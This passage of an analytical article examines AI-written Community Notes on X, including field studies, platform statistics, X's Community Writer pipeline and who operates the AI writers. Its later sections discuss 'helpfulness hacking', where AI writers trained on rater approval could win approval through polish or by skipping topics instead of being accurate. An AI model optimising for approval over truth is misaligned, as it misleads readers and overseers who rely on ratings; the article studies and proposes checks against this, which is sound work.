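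Late arrival therefore seems to account for most or all of the AI notes' deficit. The same checks suggest that AI and human notes with similar exposure are about equally likely to reach the public. The AI notes had a clearer advantage in avoiding rejection. Raters rejected 1.12% of them, compared with 4.13% of the human notes, and the gap remained when the researchers matched notes by time or required more ratings.

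The researchers' main comparison of whole notes used the same raters for the AI and human notes on each post. They kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. They then ran X's scoring algorithm on those ratings alone. The AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference.

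In this smaller data set, 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes scored high enough to be shown to the public, but the difference was not significant. The notes had only about eight ratings each, so very few of either kind could pass. The test is therefore too weak to show whether the AI notes' higher scores would lead to more of them being shown.

Li and Bakker also paired AI and human notes on the same post and compared the scores that X actually assigned. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of 1,020 pairs. Some posts had several human notes and so contributed several pairs. When every post counted equally, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time. These scores still include the AI notes' disadvantage of arriving late, so they don't contradict the result from shared raters, but they show that the AI notes' lead was too small to overcome that disadvantage reliably.

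The bot also had a higher hit rate than 85% of individual human writers. But its hit rate of 12.0% was lower than the combined rate of 13.9% for the human notes on the same posts.

### Differences by topic

The AI advantage varied by subject. These estimates are for centrist raters, on the same 0–1 scale as before:

| Topic | All posts in the study | Posts with both AI and human notes |
|---|---|---|
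| Health and medicine | 0.170 | 0.117 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| Social and cultural issues | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Economy and finance | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| Politics and elections | 0.113 | 0.095 |
| International conflicts | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Science and technology | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| AI-generated content | 0.031 | 0.016 |

Li and Bakker suggest that the bot did best on subjects with many authoritative sources. The results for health and pseudoscience fit this explanation, but the estimates are rough. When the comparison is limited to posts with both kinds of note, the health figure drops and is too uncertain to show that the bot had any advantage. The low result for science and technology fits the explanation poorly, since that subject also has many authoritative sources.

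A more concrete explanation for the weak result on AI-generated images and videos is that the bot had no specialised tools for detecting them, such as reverse image search. People wrote notes on 73% of the posts of this kind that the bot abandoned for lack of evidence, and on 94% of the sports posts it abandoned for the same reason. The comparison excludes these posts because the bot wrote no notes on them. It therefore covers only posts where the bot judged its evidence sufficient, which probably favours the bot.

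The tags that raters attached to their ratings help explain what they liked and disliked. On the same posts, 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes praised the sources, compared with 51.2% for human notes. The bot cited Reuters far more often than people did, while people relied more on posts from X itself. Raters who had complaints were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%). They were more likely to say that the post didn't need a note when the note was AI-written (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the bot had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

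Human notes with more links also tended to get higher ratings. Raters may reward visible signs of research, or the notes with more links may have been better. It isn't possible to tell which from the ratings because they don't include whether anyone opened the links.

### The AI label and the order of reading

According to *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels like the one on X's AI notes can make people think the same content is less accurate. If X's raters react this way, the label may have reduced the AI notes' measured lead. Raters who trust AI research more than a stranger's would instead increase it.

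An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the effect of an AI label may be small for good corrections. They showed 988 people a post and a correction, and told some of them whether a person or an AI had written the correction. Being told the source had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the correction. Participants who were not told were somewhat better at recognising misinformation, mainly when the correction was weaker. Regular raters on X may have stronger views about AI than these recruited participants. Li and Bakker could not measure the label's effect on X because every AI note there has it.

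The order in which people read the notes is also unknown, and it could affect their ratings. Someone who reads a human note first might use it to check the AI note, or might see little need for a second correction. This problem is greatest in the comparisons where the same people rated both kinds of note. Those comparisons remove differences between audiences, but every rater could have learned from one note before rating the other.

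The study also covers only one AI writer, as Miller and colleagues point out, and that bot ran on models from 2025. A newer model might find better evidence, and one trained on ratings might be more prone to helpfulness hacking.

Raters in the study judged helpfulness, and nobody checked the notes against known answers. The closest evidence on accuracy is the tag "incorrect", which raters chose in 24.0% of their less favourable ratings for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes on the same posts. The difference was not significant, and the tag records only errors that raters noticed or thought they had noticed.

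## What the platform's records show

X publishes its notes, their statuses and anonymised ratings, so researchers can compare all AI writers with all human writers instead of studying a single bot. The records show how quickly AI accounts came to write most of the notes the public sees. They are weaker evidence on whether AI notes are better than human ones, because people and AI accounts write about different posts.

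### The AI share of shown notes

In November 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published a count by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism covering the eight AI accounts then active. One of them, given the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle by X, already had more shown notes than any human contributor. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that X had shown 174 of the account's 1,143 notes since the start of September, or 15%. The leading human had 105 shown notes out of 443, or 24%.

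Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* has followed the AI share since February 2026. At its launch, Indicator predicted that AI would write half of all shown notes by December. It took until May. The published figures cover different periods and different groups of accounts:

| Period | Writers counted | Share of shown notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day | CJR |
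| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | All AI writers | About 22.9% (seven-day average) | Indicator |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All AI writers | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | Community Writer only | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
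| September 2026 | Six accounts running the Community Writer | 55% | DiResta |

R Street's 13.9% is lower than the January and February figures because it is an average over seven months. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in the first of those months and 8,109 in February.

The last two rows leave out AI writers that X does not run, so the total AI share was higher. According to DiResta, X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of AI-written notes in September. If the other AI writers' notes passed at a similar rate, AI wrote between 55% and 61% of the notes shown that month.

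### How AI and human notes fared

R Street Institute compared the outcomes of AI and human notes across the whole platform, using data downloaded on 23 March 2026. In just under seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Raters rejected 2.3% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones.

Most of the remaining notes were undecided. R Street therefore also calculated a "verdict success rate", the number of notes shown divided by the number either shown or rejected. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

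AI notes had a higher shown rate in every main topic category, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%). The gap was widest for satire and jokes (25.9% against 6.6%), which is surprising because AI writers often take jokes literally. But R Street sorted notes by keywords in the notes themselves, so this category probably includes many notes that correctly identify an image as satire. A note that missed the joke would be less likely to use the word "satire" and would probably fall into another category.

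The reasons raters gave fit this explanation. "Note not needed" appeared in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Raters who disliked an AI note were less likely to call it biased or speculative. One AI note correctly traced the origin of a meme character, but the post was a pop-culture joke. Another correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there.

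R Street counted 277,282 ratings in which the rater called an AI note unnecessary, or about 16% of all ratings of AI notes. These ratings don't always reflect a neutral judgement about relevance, because a rater who supports the post can say it needs no note without disputing any of the facts.

AI notes' lead over human notes in the share shown has shrunk as AI writers have produced more. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, compared notes written between February and early May 2026 and found that X showed 14.1% of the AI notes and 9.0% of the human notes. DiResta puts the rate for X's own AI accounts at about 9%, counting notes that the accounts later deleted. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

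### Why the rates are hard to compare

AI writers choose only from posts that readers have already questioned. These posts have an audience that wants a correction, and they tend to be widely seen, so notes on them are more likely to get enough ratings. Human writers can write about any post, including one that almost nobody will see.

The two groups also write different kinds of notes. X's interface lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, while R Street found that 17.6% of human notes classified the post as not misleading. Even if X had shown none of those, the shown rate for the other human notes would be only 10.9%, so this difference explains at most about a fifth of the gap.

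The "human" group includes some automated accounts, because R Street counted an account as AI only if it had joined through the official interface. CJR describes one account outside that interface that posted more than 50,000 notes in a year warning users about deceptive sites.

Comparing notes written on the same posts removes the effect of choosing different posts. The table sets R Street's results beside those from Li and Bakker's field study. The last column applies R Street's verdict success rate to both.

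| Comparison | Writer | Shown | Rejected | Shown, as share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | AI | 18.0% | 2.3% | 88.8% |
| Whole platform | Human | 8.9% | 4.1% | 68.5% |
| Same posts | AI | 13.1% | 1.1% | 92.1% |
| Same posts | Human | 18.0% | 4.1% | 81.4% |

Human notes were shown about twice as often on the posts that Li and Bakker's bot wrote about as across the platform. That rate equals the rate for AI notes in R Street's data, so the choice of posts could account for AI notes' whole lead in how often they were shown. The AI notes in the field study did worse than the human ones mainly because they arrived later.

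The AI notes' lower rejection rate holds up better, since it appears in both comparisons. Some of it may come from avoiding biased language.

Another problem with the verdict success rate is that it leaves out every undecided note, which is about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human notes in R Street's data. Some of the omitted notes had plenty of ratings but only one-sided support, so they failed the programme's own standard of winning support across viewpoints. The same-post rows show that this omission can be misleading, because the AI notes there had a higher verdict success rate although fewer of them reached the public.

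Deleting notes can raise the rate too. The Community Writer deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. A deleted note never counts as a negative verdict, so this lowers the writer's rejection rate, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

R Street nevertheless used each AI writer's verdict success rate to predict how many of 7,040 AI notes that had received too few ratings would be shown if raters evaluated them. It estimated 6,193, or 88%. This assumes that these notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate. Laprevotte's comparable estimate for undecided notes was only about a third. Laprevotte's sample was much broader, but the difference between the estimates is large enough that 88% looks optimistic.

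### Whether AI adds to human work or replaces it

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day, counting human and AI notes together, rose by 86.0% after X admitted AI writers. They compared the average for the 28 days ending 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer joined, with the average for the 28 days ending 20 September 2026.

R Street concluded that AI did not appear to be displacing human writers, because people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But its data end in March 2026, before most of the growth in AI writing. AI accounts were writing 12.7% of new notes then, and by June the Community Writer alone was writing 41%.

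More recent figures suggest that AI writers have partly added to human notes and partly replaced them. If X showed 100 notes a day before AI writers joined, an 86% rise would bring that to 186. If X's six accounts wrote 55% of those, as DiResta reports for September 2026, they contributed about 102, leaving 84 for people and all other AI writers combined. The number of human notes shown to the public therefore fell by at least 16%, while the total nearly doubled.

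This estimate is rough because the 28-day average and DiResta's figure cover slightly different dates, but the June data point in the same direction. The Community Writer had about 3,600 shown notes that month, 52% of the total, which leaves roughly 120 a day for everyone else. In R Street's data, X showed about 170 human notes a day.

AI writers may not fully explain either change. X's second scorer, which can approve notes with fewer ratings, started running in November 2025 and may have increased the total. The amount of misleading material also changes with the news. Fewer human notes were shown, but people may not have written fewer. Some of their notes may not have been shown because an AI note reached the same post first.

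Of the posts with a shown note in June, 42% had notes proposed only by AI, 30% only by people, and 28% by both. About a quarter of the posts with a shown human note never appeared in even the largest feed available to AI writers, so AI writers could not reach them.

Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That probably happened on some posts. On others, perhaps nobody would have written a note anyway, in which case the AI note was a clear addition. Some volunteers may also have planned to write a note but given up when they saw that a bot had already written one. On posts where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes, the Community Writer's was first 60% of the time, not counting deleted notes.

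A volunteer who skips a post because it already has a good note can spend the time on another, but if a volunteer stops contributing altogether, the programme loses knowledge it may need later and perhaps a rater as well. Indicator warned in early 2026 that AI writers could weaken people's incentive to contribute. X could measure the effect by keeping a random sample of posts out of the AI feeds and counting how many human notes those posts receive.

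Indicator's May 2026 report said human writers had been overtaken. That is correct for their share of shown notes, and the later figures suggest that the number of their notes shown has fallen too. Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes showed that people valued them. Raters do keep approving AI notes, but the number can also rise simply because AI accounts propose more. Over the same period, the share of proposed AI notes that X showed was falling.

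### Notes written jointly by people and AI

X's Grok model drafts collaborative notes at a contributor's request. Raters can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to make them. This process might help keep volunteers involved. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts.

X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes. One likely reason is that they received too few ratings. The median was five, even with the raters of all versions combined, and a note usually needs at least ten to be shown. Each revision also has to collect new ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

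The suggestions seem to help, since final versions had higher helpfulness scores than first drafts. Grok was much more likely to act on criticism of a source (37.7% of such suggestions) than on a value judgement (1.2%). On 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes, neither a person nor an AI account had proposed a separate note. Those posts may have been harder to correct or less widely seen, so the low success rate doesn't show that working together produces worse notes.

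### Who runs the AI writers

Early reports described the AI writers as built by outsiders. Anyone who had a verified phone number and email address and was not already a contributor could build one, and some of the first operators, such as Nathan Young, were independent developers. In May 2026 Indicator wrote that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street said it could not determine who ran the accounts, but in the same study it described the most productive ones as run by small operators, often individuals. It used that description to argue against state AI laws that such operators would struggle to follow.

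In the autumn of 2026, X published a paper on the Community Writer along with the program's code. DiResta used both, together with posts by Jay Baxter, to show that X itself operated the accounts behind most of the published AI notes. She and her co-authors at Indicator argued that X had taken back much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give users.

In X's reply, Miller and colleagues say that the company's writer works under the same conditions as any other. It runs separately from X's internal systems and uses only the public interface. It had to pass the same admission test and has the same limits on submissions, and the same algorithm and raters determine which of its notes the public sees. X has also released the code for others to use.

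This is a good answer to the suspicion that X approves its own notes, but equal rules don't give outsiders an equal chance. DiResta, whose own election bot competes with X's accounts, points out that she would have to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X, which are among the most common sources for notes. X's engineers can use both for free. X also bars developers from using its interface or content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The Community Writer, however, uses a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data.

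Submission limits apply to each account, which favours operators with several. One account may submit at most 500 notes a day. In June the Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, or about 1,400 a day, so it needed at least three accounts. Miller and colleagues say X uses several to test new features while keeping a reliable main system. Other operators may also have more than one account, but few could afford to run them on that scale.

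The volume of X's notes explains much more of its dominance than their quality, which explains little. Miller and colleagues found that, among notes with enough ratings, the Community Writer had a somewhat higher success rate than other AI writers, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.037). DiResta also counted notes with few ratings and found no clear lead.

About 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note by December 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Raters from this group can still reject a biased or mistaken note from X, but they have less control over which posts get a note. If the Community Writer tended to skip false claims that helped one side, each note it did submit could be fair and well sourced, and raters would have nothing to reject. R Street had already warned that a few high-volume operators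 could introduce a consistent slant, and the risk is greater when the operator also owns the platform. X's owner, Elon Musk, often amplifies election conspiracy theories, as DiResta notes, so X has an interest in some of the posts its program could correct or skip.

Human volunteers and independent AI writers can fill such gaps if enough of them stay active. Outside researchers can also check the Community Writer for slant. X's code lists the accounts it has used, so researchers can identify its notes in the public data and compare the posts it corrected with posts that only other writers corrected.

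## How AI writers are built to win raters' approval

X lets AI writers with a high hit rate submit more notes, which gives their developers a reason to predict what raters will approve. Developers can also use past ratings to choose between drafts or to train the model that writes them. The Community Writer does all of this. These methods should make notes more accurate if raters approve notes mainly for their accuracy, but if raters also respond to tone and polish, the software can learn to improve those instead of accuracy.

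### Training on community feedback

Li and colleagues proposed RLCF as a variation on the usual way of training language models on human preferences. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers a small group of people would prefer. They then adjust the main model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

RLCF keeps this structure but calculates the reward differently:

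1. A reward model learns from past Community Notes ratings how different kinds of rater judge notes.
2. For each new draft, it predicts the rating that each kind of rater would give.
3. Software combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which is high only if raters with different viewpoints would approve the draft.
4. Training adjusts the writer so that it produces high-scoring drafts more often.

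An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Left-leaning raters would approve draft A 90% of the time and right-leaning raters 50%, while both groups would approve draft B 75% of the time. If eight of the ten people in an ordinary preference study lean left, and each person prefers the draft that their own side approves more often, draft A wins by eight votes to two. Under the simplified scoring rule from the earlier example, draft A has an expected score of 0.40 and draft B 0.45, so RLCF would train the writer to produce drafts like B.

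RLCF therefore changes whose approval counts and how the software combines it, but the reward is still predicted approval. Neither method checks a draft against the facts, except to the extent that the raters did.

To keep the AI writer from settling on bland notes, Li and colleagues suggested also rewarding drafts with a new style or a different approach to the subject, with human-written notes as examples. Raters' written comments could serve as another training signal.

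### How well software can predict ratings

The Supernotes system, which combines existing human notes, already had a working version of the first three steps. De and colleagues, one of whom works on Community Notes at X, trained its scoring model on 2.1 million ratings. The model predicts a rating from the text of the post, the text of the note and two numbers describing the rater, leniency and viewpoint factor. The system predicts how each member of a random jury of raters would rate the note, then uses X's own formula to turn those ratings into a helpfulness score.

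The model predicted individual ratings fairly well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a post had several human notes, the simulated jury identified the one with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. De and colleagues used the jury only to choose among finished drafts and did not retrain the writer.

The jury's members differ only in leniency and viewpoint. If a cardiologist and a layperson have the same scores for both, the model predicts the same rating from them for a note about heart drugs. The model also doesn't open the pages that a note cites. A writer trained against such a jury would learn what appeals to the left and the right, but it would get no direct signal about what convinces people who know the subject or check the source.

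Wu and colleagues built HealthJudge by training a medical language model on health-related Community Notes that X's raters had approved or rejected. The model read each post and note without the note's links. On 1,000 notes it had not seen, its average accuracy across approved and rejected notes was 81%, compared with 52% before training. Software can therefore predict much of raters' approval without seeing the sources. This doesn't prove that raters ignore sources, because well-researched notes may also read differently from poor ones.

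*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which introduced a large data set of posts and notes, reported that models predicted overall helpfulness reasonably well but struggled to identify the reasons behind it. This is a problem for RLCF because a reward model that can predict whether raters will like a draft, but not why, can't favour drafts they would like for their accuracy over those they would like for their tone.

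### The Community Writer, stage by stage

The Community Writer goes further than these systems because X trained one of its note-writing models on data from the programme. Miller and colleagues describe the whole process as it ran in June 2026.

To choose posts, the program first collects those that readers have questioned. A small neural network called the Notable Post Model then predicts whether each post will end up with a note shown on it, whoever writes the note. It uses the post's content and age, how many people have seen and shared it, and the author's record, including earlier notes on their posts. Because the model predicts whether a note will succeed rather than whether the post is false, it will drop a false post if too few people are likely to see it for a note to collect ten ratings.

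Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and write notes on them. Both can search the web and X, open pages and examine images and video. Either can decline to write a note if the post doesn't need one or there is too little evidence. The first, Grok 4.20, follows detailed instructions on deciding whether an error matters to readers and on writing a convincing, concise, objective and well-sourced note. The second, CN Grok, needs only brief instructions because X trained it further on Community Notes data. It also receives links that readers suggested when they requested a note.

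Miller and colleagues say this extra training aimed to improve CN Grok's research, judgement and presentation, using information about what people had previously found helpful. They don't give a reward formula or say whether the training simulated different kinds of rater, so CN Grok's method may differ from RLCF's, though its aim is the same.

Each version of Grok writes up to three drafts, and a small language model called ClaimOpinion picks the best from each set. X trained ClaimOpinion on rating tags and note outcomes. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion.

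**Filtering.** The program then applies several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok. It predicts whether raters will approve the note, and it is more lenient when more readers want one.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the program's 100 latest shown notes and its 100 latest failures. Its instructions are to reject a draft only if it repeats a specific pattern from the failures.
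- The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with images or video. It compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of every page the note cites. If the note says that a video is being used out of context, a cited page must show exactly the same video.

If drafts from both versions of Grok pass, the program submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it may submit both.

Once a note has three ratings, the Deletion Model estimates whether it will ever be shown, and updates the estimate every minute as more ratings arrive. It uses counts of ratings and tags from raters on the left, in the centre and on the right. With three or four ratings, the program deletes the note if the model estimates a very high chance that it will fail, and from five ratings onwards a lower chance is enough. If the note is not deleted but its status is still undecided, the program tries to write a better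 one after one hour and again after three hours. Another filter blocks the new version unless it differs meaningfully from the old one.

### From 682,889 posts to 946 shown notes

The largest feed available to AI writers shows how much each stage removes. These figures count posts and cover 28 days in June 2026:

| Stage | Posts remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 | |
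| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| With at least one draft | 76,787 | 65.8% |
| With a submitted note | 8,981 | 11.7% |
| With a shown note | 946 | 10.5% |

The program submitted notes on only 1.3% of the posts in the feed, which cut the number of posts by a factor of 76. The steps after submission cut it by a further factor of 9.5. Raters still decide which notes the public sees, but only from a small set that software has already selected, largely by predicting the raters' decisions.

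The predictions seem to work well. In the smallest feed, where readers' demand for notes is strongest, 28.4% of posts with a draft later had a note submitted, compared with 11.7% in the largest feed. Yet in both feeds, X showed notes on 10.5% of the posts with submissions. The stricter filtering in the largest feed made up for the weaker demand there.

But the selection also misses posts that could have had a successful note. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which X showed a human-written note. The Notable Post Model's selection reduced that share to 55.8%, dropping about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had such a note.

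### Which stages check the evidence

Only the Screenshot Rejector and the research by the two versions of Grok deal mainly with evidence. The Notable Post Model, ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector and the Deletion Model all predict approval, and the Recent Context Rejector checks whether a note resembles ones that failed to win approval. These stages can still remove false notes, but only if raters tend to reject such notes and the software can recognise them. The Helpfulness Rejector could do this better than the others because it can search the web before predicting.

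The Screenshot Rejector is a strict test for the posts it covers. If a note fails the first comparison, the program runs three more, and the note must pass all of them. Suppose a badly sourced note has a 10% chance of passing each comparison, a well-sourced note has a 90% chance, and the results are independent. The second chance would raise the well-sourced note's overall chance of passing to 97%, while the badly sourced note's would stay at about 10%. But the test doesn't apply to text-only posts, for which the program has no separate stage dedicated to comparing the note with its sources.

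X's collaborative notes use a more general check, with a language model estimating whether Grok's draft is accurate. If a draft fails this or another quality check, the system tries again up to ten times, according to De and colleagues. Repeated attempts can weaken the filter. If Grok keeps producing inaccurate drafts and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The risk is smaller if each new attempt involves better research.

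The stages that predict approval can also reinforce each other's mistakes. Suppose the first few raters dislike an accurate note because it hurts their side, and the Deletion Model wrongly predicts that the note will fail. The program deletes the note, which then joins the 100 recent failures that the Recent Context Rejector uses as bad examples. The Rejector's instruction to look for specific patterns limits the damage, but it could still reject a similar accurate note before any rater sees it.

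X's admission test for AI writers also emphasizes approval. It covers a new writer's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must not look like harassment or abuse, and the notes must score well enough on ClaimOpinion. Five accounts had failed the ClaimOpinion requirement by June 2026. None of the three checks would detect a working link to a page that doesn't support the note.

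### The risk of optimising for approval

Invented numbers show how helpfulness hacking, or learning to please raters without being right, could affect the notes that X shows. Suppose AI writers submit 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are accurate and 100 are not:

| What changes | Accurate notes shown | Inaccurate notes shown | Share of shown notes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: raters approve 30% of accurate and 10% of inaccurate drafts | 270 | 10 | 3.6% |
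| Inaccurate drafts become more persuasive, and raters approve 30% of them | 270 | 30 | 10.0% |
| Accurate drafts become clearer, and raters approve 32.2% of them | 290 | 10 | 3.3% |

At the starting point, raters remove most of the errors. In the second row, they still reject 70% of drafts, but they approve accurate and inaccurate ones equally often, so the error rate among shown notes is the same as among the drafts.

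The second and third rows both end with 300 shown notes, up from 280, so someone who looked only at approval couldn't tell whether the writer had become clearer or more deceptive. Keith Coleman of X cited the growing number of shown AI notes as a sign that people value them, but that growth doesn't show which is happening.

Better research would only partly solve the problem. If the number of inaccurate drafts fell from 100 to 50, but raters approved 30% of accurate and inaccurate drafts alike, 5% of shown notes would be wrong, a larger share than at the starting point.

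These examples assume that a writer can win approval without improving its evidence. Two results suggest it can, although neither shows a writer doing so to pass off false claims. In one, a test of Supernotes against plain AI summaries, participants preferred the Supernote 59.1% of the time even when both drew on exactly the same human notes, although the lower end of the margin of error was 50%.

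The other result comes from De and colleagues' study of collaborative notes, which examined 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one rater's suggestion. Adopting a suggestion about formatting was associated with a rise of 0.081 in the helpfulness score, almost as much as adopting one that disputed a claim (0.085). There was no clear difference when any suggestion came with a link or could otherwise be verified. Better formatting can make an accurate note easier to understand, so these gains may be entirely deserved. But the same edits could also raise an inaccurate note's score, and 0.08 is a fifth of the score a note needs to pass.

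Optimising an AI writer for approval can also teach it to avoid some subjects. If most raters on one side reject accurate corrections on a subject, as may have happened with the Los Angeles mayoral count, notes about it rarely succeed. A model trained on those outcomes will learn to skip similar posts. Raters would then never get the chance to change their minds, and the records would show fewer failed notes but not the gap in coverage.

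### How the risk could be reduced

One answer is to check sources before predicting approval, as Wu and colleagues do in their evaluation of health notes. One AI model first decides whether the cited evidence is relevant, then whether the note represents it faithfully. HealthJudge predicts helpfulness only for notes that pass both tests, so good writing can't make up for misused evidence.

In the invented example, suppose such a check removed 80 of the 100 inaccurate drafts and mistakenly removed 45 of the 900 accurate ones. Even if raters then approved accurate and inaccurate drafts equally often, only 2.3% of shown notes would be wrong. An independent check could therefore reduce errors more than the panel did at the starting point. It would still miss notes that faithfully report a wrong or unrepresentative source, and a writer trained to pass the check might learn to exploit that weakness.

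Some evidence also suggests that raters respond to real differences in sources. In Li and Bakker's field study, raters praised the sources in AI notes more often than those in human notes. Li and Bakker checked the cited websites against credibility grades from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the reliability of news outlets. On a scale from 0 to 2, sources averaged 1.66 in AI notes and 1.53 in human notes. The grades covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source. Even so, a writer trying to please these raters would have some reason to cite better sources.

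A diverse panel gives a writer trained with reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) little reason to produce false notes that favor only one side. It offers much less protection against errors that both sides accept, and an AI that tries many versions of notes to win approval is more likely to make such errors than a volunteer who writes a few notes a week.

Li and colleagues also rely on competition from people and other AI systems, who can propose a better note on the same post. This helps if a competitor spots the error and raters compare the two notes. However, on many posts with a shown note, only AI writers proposed notes. The AI competitors may also share weaknesses, because they all have to satisfy ClaimOpinion to be admitted and can test their drafts with it, as Li and Bakker's bot did. Human competitors are therefore more valuable, particularly when they know the subject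 or can reach a source that AI writers can't.

Li and colleagues also suggest adjusting the scoring rule to account for whether a person or an AI wrote the note, if polished AI writing turns out to distort ratings. To set the size of this adjustment, X would first need to know how often raters approve inaccurate notes of each kind.

### What X's evaluation measures

The published evaluation of the Community Writer did not measure accuracy separately from raters' approval. Miller and colleagues, who all work for X's Community Notes team, measured how many notes raters approved, how often people viewed them, how many ratings they used and how quickly they appeared. They classed notes as "low quality" if raters rejected them or the writer deleted them. A false note therefore counts as a success if raters approve it, and an accurate one counts as low quality if they reject it. The evidence they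 cite for the accuracy of Community Notes comes from a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, done before X allowed AI writers.

X could already run a more informative test. On the random 10% of posts where the program may submit drafts from both versions of Grok, independent fact-checkers could assess both notes without knowing which version wrote each. If CN Grok's notes won more approval and were also more accurate, this would be good evidence that training on ratings improves the notes themselves. If they won more approval without being more accurate, the training would have improved only their appeal. The fact-checkers would also need to assess drafts that the filters blocked, because filtering could hide a difference between the models.

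## Whether human raters can keep up

The Community Writer discards most of its drafts before submission partly because ratings are scarce. Volunteers rate notes in their own time, while an AI account can propose as many as X allows. Volunteers have so far supplied enough ratings for the number of shown notes to grow, but most notes remain undecided.

### Too few ratings or one-sided support

R Street Institute (2026) analysed seven months of data and found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were undecided. Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes, 7,040 (about 31%) had not received enough ratings. The filter for notes whose ratings split sharply by viewpoint held back the other 15,459.

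In its calculation, R Street Institute assumes that more ratings could not get the notes in the larger group approved. But it says elsewhere that some of these notes may have had no raters from the other side, and that such raters could still get them approved. A note with 40 ratings from the left and none from the right still needs more ratings, because approval requires raters from both sides. The published figures don't show how many notes are in that position.

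In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. This is higher than the 31% figure, but it includes human notes, and people can write about posts that almost nobody sees.

### The cost of a shown note

R Street Institute divided all ratings by the number of shown notes and found 304 ratings per shown AI note and 908 per shown human note. It concludes that AI notes use raters' time three times as efficiently. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 52% of shown notes in June 2026 while using 22% of ratings. By those figures, all other writers together needed nearly four times as many ratings per shown note.

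These averages are far above the ten or so ratings that a note needs, because notes on popular posts attract many more. The difference in R Street's data is threefold because X showed AI notes twice as often as human notes and each AI note received about a third fewer ratings. Neither fact proves that AI notes are easier to judge, because AI writers choose posts where notes are more likely to succeed, and their notes often arrive late, when fewer people are still looking at the post.

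The averages from Li and Bakker's field study allow a fairer comparison, since they cover notes on the same set of posts:

| Comparison | Ratings per AI note | Ratings per human note | Ratings per shown AI note | Ratings per shown human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform (R Street Institute) | 54.8 | 81.3 | 304 | 908 |
| Same posts (Li and Bakker) | 59.5 | 109.9 | 455 | 610 |

On the same posts, a shown AI note took about a quarter fewer ratings than a shown human one, instead of two-thirds fewer.

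The Community Writer's early deletions also save ratings. In June, 29% of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X showed, compared with 17% for X's top human writers.

### How long a verdict takes

Among notes that received a verdict in R Street Institute's data, AI notes took about as long as human notes, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. About three-quarters of verdicts came within 15 hours, but one in ten took nearly two days or longer. The monthly median fell from about 7.5 hours to 5 during the study. The think tank interprets this as a sign that raters had adapted to AI notes and that more AI notes would not necessarily slow the process.

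But these times are weak evidence of spare capacity because they leave out every note without a verdict. If volunteers were overwhelmed, half as many notes could reach a verdict in the same time, and the median would not change. The improvement over time may also be partly due to missing slow verdicts. Notes from the last few weeks had little time to receive one, so the verdicts counted for the most recent months are mostly fast.

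A verdict can also change. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear. R Street's counts suggest that AI notes lose verdicts too, since 7,423 had reached one at some point but only 6,391 had one when the researchers downloaded the data. Later raters can therefore correct an early mistake, but only if people keep rating notes after X has shown them.

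### The arithmetic of growth

R Street's data contain 35.5 million ratings. If they cover the same period as its notes, from 1 September 2025 to 23 March 2026, volunteers averaged about 174,000 ratings a day.

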